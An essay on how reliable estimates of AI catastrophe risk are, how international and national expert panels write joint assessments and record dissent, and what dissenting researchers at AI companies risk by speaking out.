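A forecaster can estimate a risk from a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers use past accidents to estimate how likely a new driver is to crash. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say neither is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency.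 No comparable theory relates small AI failures to large ones.

The remaining option is to trust the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any other, and that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better.

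This part of the argument is weaker than the number makes it look, because it assumes a general mix of questions. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If none does, she has probably been too pessimistic, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if her estimates were right. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore reveal habitual pessimism. The main obstacle is finding a reference class of rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

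Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Combining their answers can't correct a bias they share. The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in The Irish Times that the predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless".

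The political part of the objection applies whether the estimates are too high or too low. Governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to those affected, such as companies that would lose the right to release open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think an unexplained number can't justify such restrictions. They renewed the argument in September 2026 in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, saying that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They don't reject forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and considers it extremely valuable.

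### Replies

Defenders of the estimates answer that officials can't avoid making them, because a government that does nothing about a risk is acting as though it were small or not worth reducing. A stated probability lets others see that assumption and challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for unique or distant events can be useful for policy. These are good reasons to ask experts for numbers, but they don't make the numbers accurate, and a guess of 3% is no better founded than "unlikely".

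Another reply is that forecasters can learn from smaller disasters. Tetlock helped set up the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a thousand lives, or a billion pounds, up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years. But titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would describe existing technology, whereas the worry is about later technology.

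Experts' judgements can also be used without reducing them to a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty without probabilities. A range such as 0.4% to 25% may be more useful to a decision-maker than a median, which hides that spread.

### What short-term accuracy can show

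Evidence suggests that experts have underestimated AI progress. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which experts gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should revise their dates to later years about as often as to earlier ones. Each new survey gave an earlier date than the one before, but four surveys with different respondents can't prove a bias.

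*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians accept the proof, the 30% forecast will look too low, though a single result favours the 81% forecast over it by a factor of only 2.7.

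A forecaster could underestimate how soon AI will gain new abilities and still overestimate how dangerous those abilities will make people. In the 2025 laboratory trial, far fewer novices with AI completed the core tasks than experts and superforecasters had expected.

The two scenarios in the 2026 panel help separate these judgements. If experts have underestimated progress, the rapid scenario deserves more weight. Raising its chance from 25% to 50% in the earlier calculation would increase the overall estimate for 2100 from 4% to 6%. But a good record of forecasting AI progress is almost no help in judging whether the 10% risk under rapid progress should be 1% or 40%. Hadshar likewise finds only limited evidence that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to distant ones, or that superforecasters do as well on technical subjects as on politics and economics.

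Some forecasts about harm can be checked fairly soon. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The panel's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. By then people will know roughly which scenario occurred and whether experts could predict the losses.

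## Writing a joint assessment and recording dissent

Survey estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century range from below 1% to above 25%, and officials have little to help them choose between them. Governments appoint consensus bodies to read such evidence and write down what it supports. Their reports depend on the bodies' rules as well as on the evidence. These rules determine who chooses the members, who controls the wording, who decides how to describe uncertainty, and whether members can record dissent.

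### Who appoints, writes and approves

The chair has most of the power over the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the procedures for the first two publications, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appointed the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominated a panel of advisers, who commented on drafts, and the chair decided when the advisers couldn't agree. The arrangement for the 2026 edition was similar, and Bengio and colleagues describe the advisers' contribution as technical feedback only.

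One advantage is speed. The writers finished the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on several hard tests. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note about the results, one of which he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the writers finished. A body that needed 30 governments to approve each sentence could hardly have added such a note before publication in January.

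The drawback is that the assessment depends heavily on one person's judgement, and Bengio is well known for his concern about catastrophic risk. Readers who don't share that concern may distrust the whole assessment. His choice of colleagues offers some protection. In 2026 the writers included Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers included both Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, who disagree strongly about that risk.

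The UN panel's 40 members elect two co-chairs, so no single person is in charge. Members serve for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government. They had about three months to write their first report, and held a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. Staff of the United Nations University helped draft it but answered to the members on substance. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the members had full discretion over the content, although three governments and a private fund helped pay for the work.

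The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of this kind, gives governments far more control. Governments nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects the authors from among them. The authors write long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Government delegates then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict their chapters. A government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the summary later, but governments can remove accurate statements that embarrass them. In 2014, for example, they cut a comparison of emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries from one summary, although it stayed in the chapters.

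The US National Academies, which advise the American government, give governments no control over the text of their reports. The academies choose a committee and invite public comments on the proposed members. The committee writes the report, independent experts review it, and the agency that pays for the study has no right to approve it.

| Body | Who chooses the authors | Who controls the wording | What someone who disagrees can do |
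|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2024 rules) | The chair | The chair | Government nominees can add their views in a footnote or appendix |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | The 40 members | Rely on a disclaimer that nobody has to endorse every point |
| IPCC | A bureau, from governments' nominees | Authors write the summary; governments approve each line | Governments can put their objections on record |
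| US National Academies | The academies | The committee | Committee members can publish a signed dissent |

The approval rule strongly affects how much of its draft a group can keep. Suppose each of 40 members has a 95% chance of accepting any given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 accept it is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If every sentence needed unanimous support, the group would have to delete or rewrite about 87% of its draft. Under a looser rule, almost everything would stay in, but each member would disagree with about one sentence in 20, and readers wouldn't know which. In practice, members persuade one another and look for wording that everyone can accept, and the easiest way to find it is often to make the sentence vaguer.

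The bodies also differ in how they involve people who work for AI companies. Bengio accepted no contributions from companies for the 2024 interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest. By 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, is a member of the UN panel. Excluding companies protects a body's independence, but developers hold much of the evidence and can correct mistakes that outsiders would miss. Using them as publicly named reviewers seems a reasonable compromise as long as they can't block a finding.

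### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The UN has 193 member states, so the other 72 did not vote. Several UN bodies helped select the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates.

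Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, objected that the UN had gone far beyond its remit, Euronews reported. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that economic and strategic competition will depend on. The panel cannot regulate AI, and its mandate rules out prescribing policies. But her objection makes more sense if she was worried about the panel's influence, because governments that want to regulate AI will cite its findings.

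American opposition is a practical problem for the panel because it needs evidence from American companies. By the panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. Two of the panel's members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American, but they serve in a personal capacity and can't commit their government to anything. The United States also appears to have withdrawn from the advisory panel of the other international assessment. Bengio listed a nominee from the US Department of Commerce in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues do not include the United States among the countries they list in the 2026 edition.

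### Expressing confidence and disagreement

IPCC authors use fixed terms for probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. They also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how strong and consistent the evidence is. Probability and confidence are easy to confuse. We can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while someone who knows nothing about a risk might also put it at 50%, but with very low confidence.

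Readers don't always interpret probability terms the way a report defines them. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, but in experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, people who read sentences from IPCC reports often took it to mean well below that. Their interpretations were closer to the definition when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words.

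The executive summaries of the two AI assessments of 2026 use words such as "likely", "plausible" and "may" without giving numbers. Bengio and colleagues write that economists disagree about the size of future effects on jobs. They report that "some expect job losses to be offset by new job creation", while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. This describes both positions fairly, but the reader can't tell whether economists are evenly divided or nine in ten hold one view, or what evidence would change their minds.

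Bengio and colleagues are even less definite about AI progress up to 2030. They say it could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. This describes the uncertainty honestly, but it rules out almost nothing, so an official can't use it to decide which outcome to prepare for first. They seem to have recognised the problem, because they added scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

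The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its wording sometimes hides the disagreements. The panel notes that developers increasingly use AI to write their code, which creates a feedback loop that "some forecasters expect will accelerate capability advances". In the same sentence, it adds that this makes loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might outsmart them. The panel attributes the forecast to some forecasters but states the conclusion about loss of control in its own voice, so a reader could easily miss that the conclusion depends on a disputed forecast. The panel did something similar when it treated the contrast between American and Danish jobs data as a finding about institutions.

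An older passage, in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024 (Bengio, 2024), describes disagreement better. It explains that views on severe risks often differ because experts have different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those efforts will work. An official who reads this knows which questions to ask next. The report could also have estimated how much each question contributes to the disagreement, as researchers have done for disputes about existential risk and about productivity.

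### Named dissent

The interim report also includes a dissent from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel, on a page headed "Differing views". He objected that the general tone was excessively negative. He accepted that the report described the future as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, and that this might weaken its influence on policymakers. In a second note, he asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

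Seoighe's notes are about tone and scope, and he didn't dispute the evidence for any particular risk. They are a few sentences of reported speech, with no reply from the chair. Still, it is useful for readers to know that at least one adviser thought the text was too pessimistic.

His objections may have had some effect. Near the start of the 2025 edition, the writers say that in most applications AI helps people and organisations be more effective, although Bengio doesn't connect this with Seoighe's complaint. His request for broader coverage had a less direct result. In 2026 the writers narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left human rights largely to the UN panel, which does recommend human rights assessments.

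The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions and of the UN panel's report list no section for differing views. This doesn't prove that everyone agreed, because the 2024 rules also allow dissent in footnotes, and an adviser who gets a sentence changed during drafting has no need to object later. The advisers may also feel some pressure to support the result, since they are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel's membership.

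A larger gap in the 2024 rules is that they let the governments' nominees record a dissent, but not the writers and senior advisers, who include many of the leading researchers. The writers and advisers share credit for the report, but a disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent any individual's views. Readers therefore can't tell whether Hinton and Narayanan both accept what the report says about loss of control, though their agreement would be valuable evidence of common ground.

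The UN panel's only record of dissent is a disclaimer in which members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous"). The disclaimer protects each member from being accused of endorsing a particular sentence, but readers can't tell from it where members disagree, or whether a member has one small reservation or rejects a main conclusion.

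A dissent is more useful when it identifies the claim it rejects and gives reasons, as one did in a 2002 National Academies report on fuel-economy standards. Most of the committee concluded that making American cars smaller and lighter in the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 additional road deaths in 1993. Like many risk claims now made in arguments about AI, this estimate depended on a counterfactual, in this case how many people would have died if cars had stayed heavier. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, published a signed appendix arguing that nobody understood the relationship between weight and safety well enough to give such a figure. Readers could compare their reasons with the majority's.

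An AI assessment could adopt this procedure without much delay. A dissenting member would have one page to identify the disputed sentence, propose an alternative and give the evidence, and the majority could reply at the same length. Governments and companies would quote whichever appendix suited them. That would be a small drawback if the dissent concerned a major finding, but a serious one if members used it to advertise their general opinions.

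### Understatement and the missing extremes

Experts who write together may tend to understate a danger. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of climate projections with later measurements and found more underestimates than overestimates. For example, the IPCC's best estimate was that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year after 1990, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. They argued that scientists understate dangers because they value restraint and expect to lose credibility if they sound alarmed.

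This evidence suggests a general bias but does not prove one. Climate projections cover many quantities, so people looking for underestimates can find them even if the forecasts are right on average. It is also unclear whether the pattern applies to AI. Surveyed researchers have repeatedly brought forward the date at which they expect machines to outperform people, and the o3 results surprised even Bengio. But forecasters expected too much of AI in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, and Seoighe thought the interim report overstated the danger.

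Members of the UN panel have publicly called for restraint in how people talk about AI risk. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that, at an event in New York on 21 September 2026, a reporter asked about recent warnings from people who had left AI companies. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, had said developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Barral answered that scientists should invest in working out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, complained that people had treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much, when the truth was far more nuanced.

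Ressa herself had used dramatic language less than three months earlier. In a statement that the United Nations (2026) published with the panel's report, she said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. The two statements are compatible, since a person can object to apocalyptic language and still think the risk is serious.

At the same event, Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which is where experts still disagree. He added that someone who shouts loudly can expect others to shout back, and called for a rational global discussion that included the severity of the risks. His distinction is a better guide for a consensus body than a rule about tone. A panel that softens a claim because the evidence is weak makes the text more accurate, but one that softens it because it sounds frightening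 misleads the reader. To find out which has happened, a panel could ask its members for private estimates before drafting begins and publish the anonymous results next to the agreed text.

Seeking agreement can also lead a panel to leave out the most extreme possibilities. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, examines how the IPCC dealt with the polar ice sheets. In 2001 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 its main range was 18 to 59 centimetres, but this excluded rapid changes in ice flow, the least understood part of the problem, because scientists couldn't agree on how to model them. The IPCC stated this exclusion, but a hurried reader could still conclude that the worst case had become less severe.

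Omitting outlying answers can change a risk estimate substantially. The five experts in the earlier example put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, which gives a mean of 15.2%. If a committee omits the highest and lowest answers as too eccentric, the mean of the other three is 8.7%. This cuts the expected harm by more than 40%, even though removing one expert from each end looks even-handed.

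IPCC authors later found a way to keep such possibilities in the text. In 2021 they gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added, as a low-confidence statement, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The UN panel would find it hard to print a sentence like that if it strictly applied its rule, as Ressa described it, of including only findings with broad scientific consensus. Its members could avoid the problem by seeking consensus on a different claim. Even if they disagree about the chance of losing control of AI, they might all accept that they can't rule it out and that some of them put it above 10%.

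### False balance

Authors who want to be fair to minority views can make the opposite mistake and give a weakly supported view the same prominence as a strong one. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) studied 636 articles about global warming in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing substantially to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, although climate scientists were much less divided.

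Printing the numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on an expert panel supported each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They became less able to tell the questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from those on which they were divided, even though they had seen the counts. A signed dissent could have the same effect, especially if it is well written.

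The risk of false balance in reporting on AI depends on the claim. Writing that "some experts think" criminals use AI for fraud would misrepresent the evidence, because there is little serious dispute about it. Experts are divided on extinction. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and about half put it lower, so giving both views similar space would be defensible. Authors can reduce the risk of false balance by reporting how many panel members dissented and, where a survey exists, how common the dissenting view is among researchers generally.

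### Voting and conferences

Before the General Assembly settled the UN panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested letting governments vote on the text of the panel's annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the report by consensus and include every credible position. A council of 40 member states would then try to approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The same majority could amend the wording, and any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote.

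The main argument for this is speed. Morse and colleagues point out that an annual report leaves much less time for negotiation than the IPCC has. Under their rule, no single government could hold up publication. They also expect, plausibly, that governments will take a report more seriously if they helped approve it.

The proposal's greatest weakness is that, if all 40 states voted, 27 could change a sentence against the experts' wishes. A vote is a reasonable way to decide what to study or when to publish, but the number of governments that support a factual claim has little bearing on whether it is true. Governments would also have reasons to soften findings about their own companies or military ambitions, and 14 states acting together could block the entire report. The footnotes are the best part of the plan because they let a government record its objection without changing the experts'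 text. The General Assembly adopted neither the council nor the vote, and the members of the panel it created control their own text.

A conference can produce a joint text even faster. The US National Institutes of Health used this method for disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013. A panel of people with no known stake in the answer heard evidence in public for about two days, drafted a statement overnight and presented it the next day. The public hearing let outsiders see which evidence the panel had considered. But panel members who write overnight have little time to check a difficult claim, and a determined speaker can have too much influence.

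The nearest equivalent for AI is the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. The participants set out priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. They could agree on these without agreeing on how large the risks were, since a sceptic and a pessimist may both want better tests. A conference is better suited to that kind of question than to settling the probability of a catastrophe, where the result would depend too much on whom the organisers had invited and who could afford to come.

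### Statements that people choose to sign

In 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No appointed body produced the statement. The public learned from the signatures that the people building the most advanced systems were willing to describe the risk in those terms.

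The number of signatures is much less informative. If 500 researchers in a field of 20,000 sign a statement, that is 2.5% of the field. The other 19,500 may disagree, may agree but dislike petitions, or may never have heard of it. Only a survey with a good response rate could show which. The statement also included no probability or deadline, so someone who put the risk at 0.5% and someone who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it.

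A longer document has more room for evidence and qualifications. One example is the paper that a group of researchers published in September 2026 on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But people who doubt the main claim of such a paper are unlikely to become co-authors, so readers can't tell from the list of names how widely experts share its conclusions. They should judge the paper by its arguments.

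Statements with self-selected signatories show individual views more clearly than appointed bodies' reports do. Everyone who signed the sentence about extinction endorsed all of it, but a reader of the UN panel's report can't be sure which findings a particular member agrees with.

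## Hearing minority views and counting what they cost

People who disagree with their employer or with most of their field have to decide whether saying so is worth the consequences. Those who decide it isn't keep quiet, so officials hear less disagreement than there is. To interpret a dissent, or the lack of one, a decision-maker needs a rough idea of what people stood to lose by speaking.

### What dissenters stand to lose

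A dissenting employee can lose her job, and at an AI company she may also lose the shares or similar stakes that make up much of her pay. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. The sample leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, so people who speak up probably fare better on average than this figure suggests.

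Outside critics can lose access to data. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. Facebook said their method of collecting data broke its privacy rules, while the researchers said the company wanted to stop their scrutiny. Researchers who depend on an AI company for early access to its models have reason to worry about losing that access too.

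A threat can change behaviour even if nobody carries it out. In 2003 Republican members of Congress questioned the value of research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for studies of sexual behaviour. A congressional staff member then sent the NIH, apparently by mistake, a list naming 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed their grants and withdrew none. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said they now removed words such as "AIDS" or "homosexual" from the titles and summaries of their applications. About a quarter went further, and most of these dropped whole studies. Kempner had no comparison group, and people who had changed their work may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the researchers who didn't reply had changed anything,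 those who removed words would still make up 26% of all 162.

Job security gives less protection than one might expect. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 scholars and drew up ten conclusions that psychologists consider risky to voice, mostly about sex, race and discrimination. Of the 4,603 professors they then invited to an anonymous survey, 470 answered at least some questions. For each conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Professors who were more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. Tenured professors, who are hard to dismiss, censored themselves as much as untenured ones and were just as afraid of being fired. According to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds*, the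 professors most feared ostracism, name-calling and attacks on social media, which tenure does not prevent.

Only one in ten of those invited took part, and the most fearful may have avoided even an anonymous survey. Most respondents opposed punishing colleagues on moral grounds, so some may fear a hostile majority that doesn't exist. But the fear has some basis, since *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which 4% to 11% of American faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research.

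Eminent scientists may discourage dissent without meaning to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared research areas affected by the early deaths of 452 leading life scientists with similar areas whose leaders were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by about a fifth, while papers by outsiders rose by roughly 8%. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

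Few of the scientists were journal editors or members of grant committees when they died, so they probably weren't blocking their rivals directly. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. Or the deaths may have left interesting problems for others to solve. Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI risk, where a few famous researchers lead opinion on each side.

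### Dissenters in the AI dispute

Ten years ago the fear that AI could end humanity was itself a minority view, and people who expressed it risked ridicule. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. The critics also argued that AI could do little at the time and that exaggerated fears would hold back useful research. Famous people such as Stephen Hawking could ignore the mockery, but a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic might sensibly have avoided the subject.

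#### Timnit Gebru and Google

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models, including bias and energy use. Both sides agree that managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, that she set conditions for staying, and that Google then ended her employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, but the company said it had accepted her resignation.

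Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper too late for proper review and had overlooked recent work on reducing the harms it described. Her supporters replied that Google often approved other papers at short notice. She and her co-authors published the paper in 2021. The public evidence shows that managers could stop staff from putting their names to criticism of the company's technology, but not whether they objected to the paper's quality or its message.

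#### Critics within the existential-risk field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at Oxford and Cambridge, in the small community that studies existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field depended on contested values and on the judgement of an unrepresentative group. Cremer wrote in an online post that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some colleagues had assured them the field welcomed criticism, then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders.

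Because Cremer didn't name these colleagues, outsiders can't check her account. Some readers replied that the paper's arguments were weak, which would be a legitimate reason to advise against publishing it. In 2022 members of the effective altruism movement, which supports much of this research, offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. Critics could win money, but they still risked offending a particular funder.

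Other internal sceptics seem to have suffered less for their views. Ben Garfinkel questioned the classic arguments for AI catastrophe while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, published a long list of counterarguments to the case for existential risk in 2022. But both thought the risk deserved study, and a sceptic who thinks the whole subject is a mistake is unlikely to stay long in such an organisation.

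#### OpenAI's exit terms

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity at nearly $2 million. Its writers campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, but other reports confirm the dispute. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

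The terms could still have discouraged employees from criticising OpenAI, even if the company would never have enforced them. An employee who saw a 10% chance of losing $2 million for speaking out faced an expected loss of $200,000. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

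The reason for a dismissal is often hard to establish. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.

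#### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the early stages of training AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

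His complaint was narrower than much of the coverage implied. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to force companies to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he considered the company's safety efforts sincere. He thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

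Anthropic did not comment immediately, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote "Jacob is correct here", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger believed Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He only partly supported Coxon, though. Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone before the decade ended, whereas Hubinger's extinction estimate covered the next ten years. Hubinger also kept working at the company, which Coxon had called irresponsible.

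### What silence shows

Nobody knows how many of Coxon's former colleagues privately agree with him. A panel report with no recorded dissent raises a similar question about how many members privately disagree with it. Suppose 10 of a panel's 40 members reject a conclusion, and each independently has a 20% chance of saying so. On average two will speak up, and the chance that none will is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

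Complete silence would therefore be some evidence against there being as many as ten dissenters, since it would be about nine times as likely if everyone agreed. But the evidence is much weaker if there are fewer dissenters or they are more afraid.

| Members who disagree | No dissent heard if each has a 50% chance of speaking | If each has a 20% chance | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
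| 2 | 25% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

The calculation also assumes that members decide independently whether to speak, although they all work with the same chair and may depend on the same funders. Suppose the chair is equally likely to welcome disagreement or not, and each dissenter has a 38% chance of speaking if the chair welcomes it and a 2% chance otherwise. The average is still 20%, so the expected number of dissents is still two, but the chance of hearing none rises from 11% to 41%. Silence is then only about two and a half times as likely when everyone agrees as when there are ten dissenters, so it is weak evidence of full agreement.

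A few spoken dissents don't show how many members disagree. If two members voice dissent, and each dissenter had an independent 20% chance of speaking up, the best simple estimate is ten dissenters. But the 95% interval runs from 2 to about 33, so the dissenters could be anything from a small minority to a large majority.

Silence can also make one side look stronger if speaking is riskier for the other. Suppose 100 specialists are split evenly, and 60% of those whose view is safer to express speak publicly, but only 20% of the others do. An outsider hears 30 voices on one side and 10 on the other, and concludes that three-quarters of the field agrees. Clark and colleagues warned of this kind of distortion in psychology. In AI, which view is safer to express depends on the workplace. An employee of a company about to release a product may find it risky to predict disaster, while a researcher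 whose salary comes from a foundation worried about extinction may find it risky to call the danger remote.

### How much weight a dissenter deserves

Someone who has sacrificed a lot to dissent is probably sincere. She may still be wrong, so the decision-maker also has to consider what she knows and how well her argument withstands criticism.

When several people support a minority view, the first thing to check is whether their evidence is independent. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, and an informed person is three times as likely to support it if it's true as if it's false. One supporter raises the probability to 2.9%. Three who each found separate evidence raise it to about 21%, but if all three are repeating one argument, it stays at 2.9%. In 2026 several people left AI companies with similar warnings. The Straits Times reported that a research engineer who left Google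 DeepMind in July said it might already be too late to stop AI from wiping out humanity. These warnings would be stronger evidence if each came from a separate test or incident than if they reflected conversations within one professional circle.

A dissenter may have better access to evidence for some claims than for others. Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger's reply partly confirms his account. He was also well placed to notice what he described to Mills as perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help staff justify pressing ahead. But his work on training models gives him less authority on whether humanity can recover from a loss of control, or on what governments will do. His warning that events could be out of control by the end of 2027 is a forecast and should be judged like anyone else's.

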